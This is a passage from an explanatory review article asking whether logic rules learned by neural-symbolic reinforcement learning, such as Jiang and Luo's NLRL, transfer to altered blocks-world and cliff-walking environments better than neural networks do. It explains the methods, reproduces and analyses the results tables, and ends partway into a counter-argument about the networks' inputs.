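# Do rules learned by neural-symbolic reinforcement learning generalise to similar environments?

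## Reinforcement learning, logic rules and what counts as a similar environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Many of the field's famous results, such as those in Atari video games and Go, came from deep reinforcement learning, which stores what the agent has learned in the weights of a neural network. Neural-symbolic reinforcement learning also uses trial and error, but it stores what the agent has learned in explicit symbols, typically logic rules that a person can read.

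The people who build such systems want rules that are readable, but they also expect the rules to keep working when the environment changes slightly, in cases where a network would fail. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as a slight change, which is hard to define.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

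Cliff-walking, a standard teaching example, is a small environment with all of these parts. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses a version on a 5 by 5 grid to test a system that learns logic rules. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the squares between them are the cliff. Reaching the goal earns 1 and entering the cliff earns -1, and either one ends the episode. Each step carries a penalty of 0.02, and the episode ends after 50 steps if the agent has reached neither. The shortest safe route is one step up, four to the right and one down, so the best possible total is 1 - 6 × 0.02 = 0.88. An agent that wanders safely until time runs out scores about -1, which is about the same as stepping straight into the cliff.

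A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, and the goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the 0.88 above is an undiscounted sum.

Policy-gradient methods search for such a policy directly. The policy contains adjustable numbers, θ, and training repeats a short cycle. The agent plays an episode, drawing each action at random according to its current probabilities. The algorithm compares the rewards that followed each action with what it had predicted for that state; the difference is the action's advantage. It then changes θ slightly, so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. In symbols, the change follows the gradient

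∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

where J is the expected return and Aₜ is the advantage of the action at step t. Suppose an early episode of cliff-walking ends with a step to the right from the starting corner, straight into the cliff. If the algorithm had predicted a better total than -1 from that corner, the advantage of the step is negative, and the change in θ pushes its probability down. An episode that stumbles on the goal tends to make every move along its path more likely, wasted moves included, and only repetition separates the useful moves from the rest.

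The formula requires only that small changes in θ produce small, computable changes in the action probabilities, so θ can hold weights attached to candidate logic rules instead of the weights of a neural network. Jiang and Luo use the same basic method to train their rules and the neural network they compare them with.

The formula also explains why a policy can work very well in one part of an environment and fail in another: training adjusts the policy on the states that the agent visits. Once a cliff-walking agent has found the route along the second row, it rarely visits the upper rows again, so a network's output there is a by-product of training on other squares.

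### Unreadable policies and fragile ones

A neural network stores its policy as many numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, write that it is hard to find out what a network has learned and how far that learning extends beyond the training data. An engineer who wants to check a policy for safety, or repair it, has to rely mostly on observing its behaviour. Logic rules are easier to inspect, though Evans and Grefenstette concede that rule sets become less readable when they are long and full of machine-made concepts.

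The other complaint is fragility, and much of the evidence that first made it a research topic dates from 2018. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in grid mazes. Groups of agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and all reached the best possible reward in training. On new mazes their results differed greatly, and the agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on every type of maze.

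A second experiment showed how much of this was memorisation. The researchers randomly flipped the sign of objects' rewards in the training mazes, with a probability of up to one half. At one half, an object's appearance no longer predicts its value, so there is nothing general to learn. Agents trained on only a few mazes still scored close to the maximum on those mazes.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many different training levels an agent needs in order to generalise. In their game, CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, and the experimenter can generate as many levels as needed. With a standard network, overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that trained on a new level in every episode did best on levels they had never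 seen. Larger networks helped, and so did standard remedies from other areas of machine learning, such as penalising large weights or masking random patches of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of those remedies. Zhang and colleagues had found that added randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting in their mazes, so its benefit seems to depend on the game, as Cobbe and colleagues expected.

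The most extreme case is training on a single level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents that trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on other levels.

Later work has shown that networks can do far better when training is broad enough. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a neural agent on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, then tested it on hand-designed ones. With no further training, it solved most of the small puzzles and some of the medium-sized ones, and made slow progress on the large ones. The hand-designed puzzles were new to the agent, but the random generator could in principle have produced each of them, so this tested the agent on new examples within a very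 wide range.

*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) still describes agents as typically unable to move to settings that differ even slightly from training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports large drops in performance on simplified Atari games. The evidence fits the claim that networks trained on few variants of a task often fail on a new one, which is narrower than the claim that networks do not generalise. The distinction matters for toy worlds such as cliff-walking, where Jiang and Luo trained on only one variant.

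### Atoms, rules and forward chaining

The blocks world is the other toy environment that recurs in this field. Labelled blocks stand in columns on a floor, and the agent moves them one at a time. Only the top block of a column can move, to the floor or onto another column, and an illegal move changes nothing. Jiang and Luo use four blocks, a to d, and set three tasks, which are to gather scattered blocks into one column, spread a column out over the floor, or put one particular block onto another. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each step before it, and the limit is again 50 steps. There is no cliff, so the worst outcome is reaching the step limit without completing the task.

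A logic description of a state is a list of atoms. A predicate names a property or a relation, such as on, and an atom applies it to objects or variables: on(d,floor) means that block d stands on the floor. By convention, objects have lower-case names and variables have capitals. Suppose a, b and c form one column, with a at the bottom, and d stands alone. The list is then

on(a,floor), on(b,a), on(c,b), on(d,floor), top(c), top(d)

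The experimenter also gives the agent background knowledge, a set of facts, before training. In the blocks world, this includes isFloor(floor), which identifies the floor. In cliff-walking, the facts are which number from 0 to 4 is smallest, which is largest, and which follows which.

A rule, or clause, states that one atom holds whenever a list of other atoms holds. Jiang and Luo's system learned this one while training on the stacking task:

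pred2(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)

The arrow runs from right to left, so if X is on Y and Y is the floor, then pred2 is true of X. Pred2 therefore means "directly on the floor". The name is arbitrary because the system invented the predicate during training, without being told that such a concept would be useful.

A computer applies rules like this by forward chaining. It takes the current list of atoms and looks for ways to replace the variables with objects so that everything to the right of the arrow is on the list. With X = a and Y = floor, both on(a,floor) and isFloor(floor) are there, so it adds pred2(a). With X = b and Y = a, it finds on(b,a) but no isFloor(a), and adds nothing. With X = d and Y = floor it adds pred2(d). Other rules can then build on the new atoms. Jiang and Luo mention a compact rule that would pick out the block to move:

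pred4(X) ← pred2(X), top(X)

In the second round this adds pred4(d), since d is on the floor with nothing above it, and leaves out a, which has b on top. The process stops when a round produces nothing new. Written generally, one round turns a set of atoms F into

F ∪ { head·σ : the rule is in R, and every body atom·σ is in F }

where R is the set of rules, σ is a replacement of variables by objects, the head is the atom to the left of the arrow and the body is the list to its right. Evans and Grefenstette made a version of this procedure in which atoms have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and rules carry weights, so that gradients can flow through the deduction. Jiang and Luo's system builds on theirs.

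The rule for pred2 is lifted, meaning it uses variables instead of the names of particular blocks. The unlifted version, pred2(a) ← on(a,floor), applies only to block a. If blocks e, f and g are added, the lifted rule applies to them immediately. Policies that depend on a fixed input layout cannot extend to new objects in this way. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) describes policies for simulated StarCraft battles that could not run after the number of units changed, because this also changed the layout of the observation.

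This is why one might hope that rules transfer. It guarantees that a lifted rule can be applied to a larger problem, but whether the rule selects a good action there can only be checked on that problem.

### Training contexts and test contexts

Researchers studying transfer usually describe a family of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts as its common framework. A context is a setting that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as the number of a game level, the friction of a surface or the size of a grid. Each context defines one ordinary Markov decision process, with its own starting states, transitions and rewards. The available actions stay the same across contexts.

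The experimenter chooses a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. The agent trains only on C_train and is then tested on C_test without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. The higher its average return on C_test, the better it generalises. In Jiang and Luo's cliff-walking experiment, C_train contains only the 5 by 5 grid with its start at the bottom left. C_test contains three other starting squares on the same grid, plus grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7.

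The blocks world fits the definition less neatly. With four blocks and the floor, there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible move atoms, most of them illegal at any moment. Adding a fifth block raises the number to 36, so the set of actions grows unless the experimenter reserved room for the extra actions from the start.

Many papers also report the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = average return on C_train - average return on C_test

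A small gap between training and test returns doesn't necessarily mean that a policy performs well. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random in both environments is likely to have a gap of zero, so they recommend looking first at the test return itself.

Test returns need a reference point, such as the return from random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured that return on the held-out levels of eight arcade-style games. In the game miner, random play earned 1.17. Trained agents with the same weights, playing the same levels, earned 5.93 when they drew their actions from the learned probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. So when a network is reported to do "worse than random" on a changed task, part of the reason may be how the tester turned probabilities into actions.

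Some test contexts are new draws from the distribution that supplied the training contexts, as when an agent trains on 200 randomly generated levels and then plays others from the same generator. Others come from outside that distribution, and Kirk and colleagues divide these into several cases. An agent trained on grids of size 5 and 7 must interpolate to handle size 6, while one trained on size 5 must extrapolate to handle size 7. In an intermediate case, each feature of the test is familiar but the combination is new, such as a known grid size with a starting corner that the agent has met only on other sizes.

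Kirk and colleagues use block-stacking to show that generalising can require different abilities. An agent may have to stack familiar blocks in a new arrangement, cope with more blocks, or ignore a change of colour, and success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. When an agent trains in a single context, as in the toy worlds, almost any change formally falls outside the training distribution, even one that a person would hardly notice.

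### Similar by what measure?

The contextual framework sorts tests into kinds but does not measure how far apart two environments are, and no such measure is generally accepted. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) describes many rival definitions. Some compare the models themselves. One treats two states as close if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states, and another measures how likely it is that a piece of experience from the new task could have come from the old one. Other definitions compare performance, for example by how much an agent gains on the new task from reusing what it learned on the old one.

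Visús and colleagues consider that gain, in some ways, the best measure of similarity, but the experimenter can usually compute it only after the agent has learned the new task. A more serious problem for testing whether rules transfer is that if "similar" means that reuse helped, rules transfer to similar environments by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify in advance how the environments will differ, using a criterion other than that gain.

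*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) offers a distinction that is easier to use, based on whether the agent could have reached the test's starting state during training. In cliff-walking, the agent could have walked to the top left corner from its usual start, but it could not have reached a 6 by 6 grid. In the blocks world, it could generally have reached another arrangement of the same four blocks, but not one with a fifth block.

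A policy that is optimal in every reachable state will pass the first sort of test, so failure there may mean only that the agent explored too little. In Weltevrede and colleagues' grid world, agents that explored for longer did better from new starting states, though their training return barely changed. They also did better in room layouts that they could not have reached in training.

How similar two environments are also depends on how their states are represented. In one of Jiang and Luo's altered starts for the stacking task, all four blocks are on the floor, as in training, but the two on the right are swapped. Their atoms record what each block stands on but not left and right, so the altered start has exactly the same atoms as the training start. The neural network in the same comparison takes a grid of block positions as input, so the swap gives it a starting input that it never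 received in training.

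## The case that learned rules transfer

The argument for transfer is that a lifted rule names no particular block, so it isn't tied to the four blocks the agent trained on. Driessens, Ramon and Croonenborghs made this case for an earlier generation of rule learners in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization*. They argue that if a learning algorithm has to write its policy with variables instead of concrete objects, the policy carries over naturally to any problem with the same structure, even one with different or more objects.

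Part of this needs no experiment. Rules without names treat all objects alike, so if someone renames the blocks throughout a state, forward chaining derives the same atoms as before with the new names in them. For any renaming ρ that leaves the background knowledge unchanged,

π(ρ(a) | ρ(s)) = π(a | s)

where s is a state and a is an action. A column with block c on top of d differs from a column with d on top of c only by such a renaming. A rule-based policy that can take one of them apart will therefore do equally well on the other, while an ordinary neural policy may fail on the column it has never met.

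The guarantee covers renaming blocks, but not going from four blocks to five. A lifted rule can also be wrong for the task. For example, move(X,Y) ← top(X), isFloor(Y) moves every top block to the floor, which helps to unstack a column but not to build one, however many blocks there are. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that rules earning a high return in the training environment will mostly suit the whole family of tasks. Its proponents believe this because restricting the language to short rules, with only variables and few predicates, leaves little room for a long list of special cases. Evans and Grefenstette call this restriction a strong language bias, and credit it for the ability of rule learners to generalise from a handful of examples.

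### Relational reinforcement learning

Relational reinforcement learning dates from the late 1990s, before deep reinforcement learning, and describes states, actions and policies in terms of objects and the relations between them. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Dzeroski et al. (2001) trained agents in the blocks world without telling them what their actions would do. They report that the relational description let the agents abstract from specific goals and reuse earlier learning in new, more complex situations.

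The saving in training is clearest with goals. An ordinary agent might learn to put block 3 on block 5, whereas a relational agent learns to put X on Y, so one round of training covers every pair of blocks. Driessens and colleagues present a policy of this kind that works for any number of blocks. It is a decision tree, a flowchart of tests that classifies a proposed move as "optimal" or "non-optimal".

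To get that tree, Driessens and colleagues had to give the learner an extra predicate, above(X,Y). An agent that wants to put one block on another must first clear away whatever stands on either of them. Without this predicate, a tree needs a separate test for each height (X is on A, X is on something that is on A, and so on), so a tree learned with four blocks has no branches for a column of seven. They note that the algorithm could still find an optimal tree for the training world without the predicate, but that tree would not transfer as easily. They also restrict their claim to tasks whose goals have the same structure. For example, a policy for putting X on Y is of little direct use for building one tall column.

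Jiang and Luo have their own criticisms of this older work. Designers gave most of its algorithms helpful predicates, such as one that counts blocks, and the algorithms scaled poorly. They also relied on operations that have no gradient, so they could not use the methods that had made deep reinforcement learning successful.

### Rules that gradient descent can learn

The missing piece came from inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that finds rules from labelled examples. The user supplies background facts, a list of atoms that should follow from them and a list of atoms that should not. The program looks for rules that separate the two lists. To learn which numbers are even, for instance, Evans and Grefenstette's system received zero(0), succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on up to 10, with a label for each number. One solution it found was

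```
target(X) ← zero(X)
target(X) ← target(Y), pred(Y,X)
pred(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

Here target means "even". The system invented pred, which holds when Y is two more than X.

One classical method generates every rule that fits a given pattern, attaches an on/off switch to each, and searches for a setting that gets every example right. A single wrong label can make the search fail. Evans and Grefenstette replaced the switches with weights in their graded forward chaining that gradient descent can adjust. Their method, differentiable inductive logic programming, still performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training labels wrong.

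Their system cannot write a rule that names a particular object, so it is, in their phrase, "doomed to generalise". They illustrate this with the counting game Fizz-Buzz, in which players say "Fizz" at multiples of 3. From labels for the numbers 0 to 6, the system learned that 0 is a Fizz number and that any number three above a Fizz number is one too. Applied repeatedly, those rules give 9, 12 and every later multiple of 3. By contrast, a neural network built by the programmer Joel Grus and trained on the numbers from 100 to 1,024 failed on the numbers below 100 in every run.

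Rules cannot name particular objects, but the experimenter can get round this by defining a predicate for an object in the background knowledge, as with zero(0) here or isFloor(floor) in the blocks world. Training also does not always succeed. For "Buzz", the multiples of 5, only 30% of random starting weights led to a correct solution, even though the system could reuse the predicates it had invented for Fizz. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the training many times and keeping the rules with the lowest training error, because generality is already built in. This is the strongest form of the case for transfer, since it implies that rules that fit the training data need no check on separate test data. Logic alone does not ensure this, because two sets of rules can agree on every training example and disagree on the next one.

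Their system could also invent the kind of predicate that Driessens and colleagues had to supply. In one task it learned which points in a diagram of points and arrows lie on a loop, and on the way it invented a predicate for "there is a path from X to Y":

```
pred(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
pred(X,Y) ← pred(X,Z), pred(Z,Y)
```

Replacing *edge* with *on* turns this into a definition of *above*. The system solved the task from every random start. The length of the path the rules can cover still depends on how many rounds of deduction the experimenter sets in advance.

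### From a state to a set of conclusions

All of that relied on labelled examples, and in reinforcement learning nobody labels the right move. Jiang and Luo's system, Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, keeps the differentiable deduction and learns from reward. Its policy is a chain of three functions:

π(s) = p_A( f_θ( p_S(s) ) )

The state encoder p_S turns the raw state into atoms and adds the background knowledge. The deduction f_θ applies the weighted rules, and the action decoder p_A turns the results into action probabilities. Jiang and Luo wrote the encoder and the decoder by hand, so training changes only θ, the numbers that determine the rule weights.

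In the blocks world, a policy trained on four blocks can run on five without changes, because the trainable weights belong to rules and not to objects. The deduction works on a valuation vector, which has one entry between 0 and 1 for every ground atom, meaning a predicate applied to specific objects. Entries for atoms in the state description and the background knowledge start at 1, and all others start at 0. With four blocks and the floor, the vector has 120 entries: 25 each for on, move and the two invented two-argument predicates, and 5 each for top, isFloor and the two invented one-argument predicates. A fifth block lengthens the vector to 168 entries but adds no trainable weights.

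The candidate rules come from templates that fix how many arguments the head has, how many extra variables the body may use and whether the body may contain invented predicates. The system generates every rule that fits a template, with two atoms in each body. If a template allows one argument, one extra variable and no invented predicates, the variables X and Y can fill on in four ways, top in two and isFloor in two. This gives eight possible atoms and 36 unordered pairs. Six pairs are excluded because they do not contain X, the variable in the head, which leaves 30 candidates. One of them is the rule for pred2. Jiang and Luo used the same templates for the invented predicates in every task but chose the templates for the action predicates separately for each task, which is one of several ways people shape the result.

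Each candidate j has a trainable number θⱼ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

wⱼ = exp(θⱼ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ)

The weights of all the candidates for one rule add up to 1, so one candidate's weight can rise only if others fall. If 30 candidates start with equal weights, each weight is about 0.03. By the end of training, one candidate often has a weight above 0.9, and people read that candidate as the rule.

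Evans and Grefenstette gave a weight to each pair of candidates that could jointly define a predicate, whereas Jiang and Luo give each candidate its own weight. With two lists of 30 candidates, this reduces the number of weights from 900 to 60. Evans and Grefenstette had also tried separate weights but found them much less effective on their own tasks. Jiang and Luo got them to work, and report that the change saves memory and allows longer chains of invented predicates.

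One round of deduction turns the current vector eₜ into

eₜ₊₁ = e₀ + ⊕ₙ Σⱼ wₙⱼ hₙⱼ(eₜ)

Here hₙⱼ(eₜ) holds whatever candidate j for rule n would derive from the current vector in one round of forward chaining. It multiplies the truth values of the two atoms in the body, and if several substitutions lead to the same conclusion, it keeps the largest product. The inner sum averages these results over the candidates, according to their weights. The symbol ⊕ stands for the probabilistic sum,

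a ⊕ b = a + b - ab

which combines separate rules for the same predicate. If one rule supports an atom to degree 0.6 and another to degree 0.5, the atom gets 0.8. The result can never exceed 1, and a change in either input still changes it. Evans and Grefenstette, who used the same operation to merge old and new conclusions, had first tried taking the larger of the two values and found that it impeded the gradients. Adding e₀ restores the original facts after each round, and the system repeats the round a fixed number of times.

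### From conclusions to an action

The final vector contains a value for each action atom, such as up() or move(c,b). Call this value l(a), let σ be the sum of the values over all actions, and let |A| be the number of actions. The action decoder then sets

p(a) = l(a) / σ, if σ ≥ 1

p(a) = l(a) + (1 - σ) / |A|, if σ < 1

In the lower case, the probability that the rules leave unclaimed goes to all the actions in equal shares.

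Jiang and Luo's formula for turning rule values into action probabilities drives the weights towards 1. In cliff-walking, which has four actions, if the rules give up() a value of 0.3 and the other moves 0, the formula splits the remaining 0.7 equally among all four. The probability of up() is then 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475, so the agent does something else more than half the time. If up() is the right move, the agent gets more reward by strengthening the rule, and at a value of 0.98 the probability reaches 0.985. If the decoder instead divided each value by the sum, up() would already have a probability of 1 at a value of 0.3, and a stronger rule would bring no extra reward.

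Jiang and Luo describe this design as crucial in practice for learning readable rules that generalise. With simple division, the agent only had to keep the right action slightly ahead of the others, and it learned what they call "tricky policies". This matters for transfer, plausibly because a single dominant candidate is nearly the whole policy. When 30 weak candidates share the weight, the action depends on the balance among them, which an unfamiliar state can upset.

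Training follows the policy-gradient cycle, with θ now standing for the numbers that determine the rule weights. Suppose an agent still acting almost at random makes the move move(c,b), and the move has a positive advantage. The gradient passes back through the decoder and each round of deduction, and tends to raise the weights of the candidate rules that contributed to move(c,b). Those rules contain variables, so the same adjustment can also make move(d,b) more probable, along with similar moves in states the agent has not visited. In a network that receives the positions of c and d as separate inputs, learning about c need not change how the network treats d. Training the rules also uses a small neural network, but only to estimate the expected rewards from which the algorithm computes advantages.

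### The stacking rules at work

For the task that Jiang and Luo call STACK, in which the agent gathers scattered blocks into one column, training produced five rules. The number before each rule is its weight:

```
0.964  pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)
0.970  pred2(X)   ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
0.923  pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)
0.960  pred3(X)   ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)
0.903  move(X,Y)  ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)
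```

In the state ((a,b),(c),(d)), each inner bracket lists one column from bottom to top, so b stands on a, while c and d stand alone.

In the first round, pred1 pairs every block with every block that has nothing on it, which gives 12 atoms. Jiang and Luo concede that pred1 means nothing useful by itself, but later rules use it to test indirectly that one thing is a block and another has nothing on it. Pred2 is true of the blocks on the floor, which are a, c and d.

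In the second round, pred3 holds only for b, the one top block that stands on another block. Pred4(X,Y) holds when X stands on the floor with nothing on it and Y is any block, so X can be c or d.

In the third round, the rules take the block to move from pred4 and the destination from pred3. They derive move(c,b) and move(d,b), both of which are optimal.

If a fifth block, e, is added on the floor, the state description gains on(e,floor) and top(e). With the same weights, the first round adds pred2(e), the second adds pred4(e,b), and the third adds move(e,b) to the two earlier moves. Each of these moves makes the column one block taller and leaves one fewer loose block, however many loose blocks there are. In this case, the rules apply to the larger problem and also produce good moves in it.

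Because the weights are below 1, the policy is a little less decisive than the bare rules. If we ignore candidates with small weights, pred3(b) is 0.960 × 0.964 = 0.925 and pred4(c,b) is 0.923 × 0.970 × 0.964 = 0.863. Move(c,b) therefore gets 0.903 × 0.925 × 0.863, or about 0.72, and so does move(d,b). Their sum is above 1, so the agent chooses between the two with equal probability and never takes any other action. When only one loose block is left, the single good move has a value of 0.72, and the decoder spreads the other 0.28 over all 25 actions, most of which are illegal and just waste a step.

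When all four blocks are on the floor, no rule applies, so the agent moves at random until one block stands on another. An episode should therefore take about four and a half actions on average, where three would be enough. That gives a return of roughly 0.91, which matches the 0.910 that Jiang and Luo measured.

### The tests and their results

Jiang and Luo trained the agent in one environment for each of five tasks, then tested it in five altered versions of that environment. Three of the tasks use blocks: STACK, UNSTACK (spread a column over the floor) and ON (put one particular block onto another). The other two are cliff-walking and a windy version of it, in which the agent has a 10% chance at each step of moving down regardless of the action it chose. The altered versions of the block tasks have two rearranged starts and worlds with five, six and seven blocks. Both cliff-walking tasks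 use the same new starting squares and larger grids.

For comparison, they trained a fully connected neural network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Its input was the agent's coordinates in cliff-walking and a grid of block positions, with room for seven blocks, in the block tasks. They used a random player as a second baseline and value iteration, a planning algorithm, to compute the best possible return. Each figure below is an average over 500 test episodes. The rules come from the first training run, and the network is the one of five that did best in training.

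| Task | Environment | Learned rules | Neural network | Random play | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | training | 0.937 | 0.940 | -0.807 | 0.940 |
| | top two swapped | 0.936 | -0.940 | -0.827 | 0.940 |
| | two columns | 0.958 | -0.852 | -0.522 | 0.960 |
| | 5 blocks | 0.915 | -0.980 | -0.948 | 0.920 |
| | 6 blocks | 0.891 | -0.980 | -0.980 | 0.900 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.868 | -0.980 | -0.980 | 0.880 |
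| STACK | training | 0.910 | 0.940 | -0.292 | 0.940 |
| | right two swapped | 0.913 | -0.980 | -0.240 | 0.940 |
| | two columns | 0.897 | -0.980 | -0.215 | 0.940 |
| | 5 blocks | 0.891 | -0.980 | -0.718 | 0.920 |
| | 6 blocks | 0.856 | -0.980 | -0.905 | 0.900 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.828 | -0.980 | -0.973 | 0.880 |
| ON | training | 0.915 | 0.920 | -0.837 | 0.920 |
| | top two swapped | 0.912 | -0.980 | -0.821 | 0.920 |
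| | middle two swapped | 0.914 | -0.980 | -0.853 | 0.920 |
| | 5 blocks | 0.890 | -0.980 | -0.949 | 0.900 |
| | 6 blocks | 0.865 | -0.980 | -0.975 | 0.880 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.844 | -0.980 | -0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff-walking | training | 0.862 | 0.877 | -1.096 | 0.880 |
| | start top left | 0.749 | -0.980 | -1.115 | 0.840 |
| | start top right | 0.809 | -0.980 | -0.966 | 0.920 |
| | start centre | 0.859 | -0.917 | -0.952 | 0.920 |
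| | 6 by 6 grid | 0.841 | -0.934 | -1.101 | 0.860 |
| | 7 by 7 grid | 0.824 | -1.122 | -1.107 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff-walking | training | 0.663 | 0.649 | -1.129 | 0.769 |
| | start top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | -1.376 | 0.837 |
| | start top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | -1.089 | 0.920 |
| | start centre | 0.672 | 0.859 | -1.082 | 0.868 |
| | 6 by 6 grid | 0.345 | -1.110 | -0.907 | 0.748 |
| | 7 by 7 grid | 0.506 | -1.161 | -1.077 | 0.716 |

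The rules beat both the network and the random player in all 20 altered environments without wind. In UNSTACK with seven blocks, for example, the rules scored 0.868 out of a possible 0.880, while the network scored -0.980 despite being perfect in training. A score of -0.980 means the episode ran out of steps. In 15 of the 25 altered environments, the network got that score with no variation, so it did not reach the goal once in 500 attempts.

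The swaps came out as the renaming argument predicts. UNSTACK with the top two blocks swapped is the training task under other names, and the rules scored 0.936 there against 0.937 in training. The worlds with more blocks are the better test, since no guarantee covers them. In UNSTACK, the distance from the optimum grew from 0.003 in training to 0.012 with seven blocks, and in ON it grew from 0.005 to 0.016. STACK was weaker, with a shortfall of 0.030 in training and 0.052 with seven blocks. (The listed optimum for STACK from two columns seems to be a slip. Two moves are enough to merge two columns of two blocks, and that would earn 0.960.)

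In cliff-walking, changing the starting square hurt the rules' performance more than moving to a 7 by 7 grid, although the new grid probably looks like the bigger change. On the 7 by 7 grid the rules earned 0.824, while the network earned -1.122. The optimum was 0.840, so the rules fell short by 0.016, no more than in training. Once the background knowledge specifies the new last column, the same rules take the agent up, along the second row and down at the far edge. When the agent started from the top right corner of the training grid, the rules earned 0.809 out of a possible 0.920, because the agent keeps bumping into the right-hand wall on its way down. On the training route it descends only one square, so it loses little reward this way.

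The rules did worst in the windy task. Their mean return was 0.345 on the 6 by 6 grid and 0.506 on the 7 by 7 grid, where the optimal returns were 0.748 and 0.716. The standard deviation on the 6 by 6 grid was 0.736, which, together with the mean, would fit an agent that fails in roughly one episode out of five and does well in the rest. The rules still did better than the network on both larger grids, where the network failed completely, but the network did better from all three new starting squares.

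### Later versions of the argument

Recent work repeats the reasoning almost unchanged. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) presents relational policies as a natural solution to the generalisation problem because they can handle a varying number of objects. *GRAIL* (2026) calls Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning pioneering and names two successors, NUDGE and BlendRL, which learn more complex programs and combine rules with neural policies. It adds that these systems are all limited because people still have to specify the predicates by hand.

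*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics method that learns rules from demonstrations of a task. The method works backwards from the goal to find which conditions each action needed, then replaces the objects in the resulting rules with variables. The rules can solve planning problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute, leaving aside the physical movements, which a neural network controls. This is good evidence that lifted rules can work on problems much larger than their training examples. It is weaker evidence about rules that an agent finds by trial and error, because successful demonstrations already contain the right actions.

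The method in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) trains a neural policy with reinforcement learning, records its decisions and then searches for a short list of logic rules that reproduces them. In one test, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 by 8 grid. Nine rules from that grid earned average returns of 0.947 on a 6 by 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 by 16 grid. Decision trees that used cell coordinates matched the rules on the training grid but earned nothing on the others.

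The same method did poorly at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the observation is a short list of measurements with no objects or relations. The rules earned less reward than ordinary decision trees in all fifteen training runs. The argument for transfer therefore applies only where the task depends on relations between objects. Garrido-Merchán also credits the success on the grids to the relational description of the state, not to the choice of a logic program over a tree.

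Jiang and Luo conclude more broadly that their system learns near-optimal policies in training and is superior to the neural network in interpretability and generalisation. The returns support the claim about generalisation for small changes to small worlds, where the rules kept working and the network they trained mostly did not. It is harder to establish why the rules transferred. If they transferred because they are lifted, then a network given the same relational description and comparable training should still do worse, and the rules should also keep working after changes less favourable to them than an extra block or a wider grid.

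## The case that inputs and training explain the difference

The rules and the neural network that Jiang and Luo compared differed in their inputs as well as in how they stored a policy. The rules worked on atoms, while the network worked on positions. When the environment grew, the rules' background knowledge grew with it, but the network's input gained nothing comparable. Some researchers think such differences explain most of why neural policies do poorly in transfer tests. In their view, the networks had unsuitable inputs, trained on too narrow a range of situations, or followed a reward that encouraged risky behaviour. If they are right, a neural policy should transfer about as well as rules once the experimenter fixes these problems.

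### The inputs of the 2019 network

In the block tasks, the network's input was a 7 × 7 × 7 array. Each entry was 1 if a particular block stood at a particular position, and 0 otherwise. The array had room for seven blocks because the largest test used seven, but training used only a, b, c and d. The entries for e, f and g, 147 of the 343, were therefore 0 throughout training.

A weight on an input that is always 0 cannot learn anything. If the weight wᵢⱼ carries input xᵢ to hidden unit j, gradient descent changes it in proportion to

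∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼ · xᵢ

where L is the quantity that training minimises and δⱼ is the rate at which L changes with the total input to unit j. When xᵢ is 0, so is the change. The weights for block e end training at the random values they started with, and when e turns up in a test, they add arbitrary amounts to the units that determine the move.

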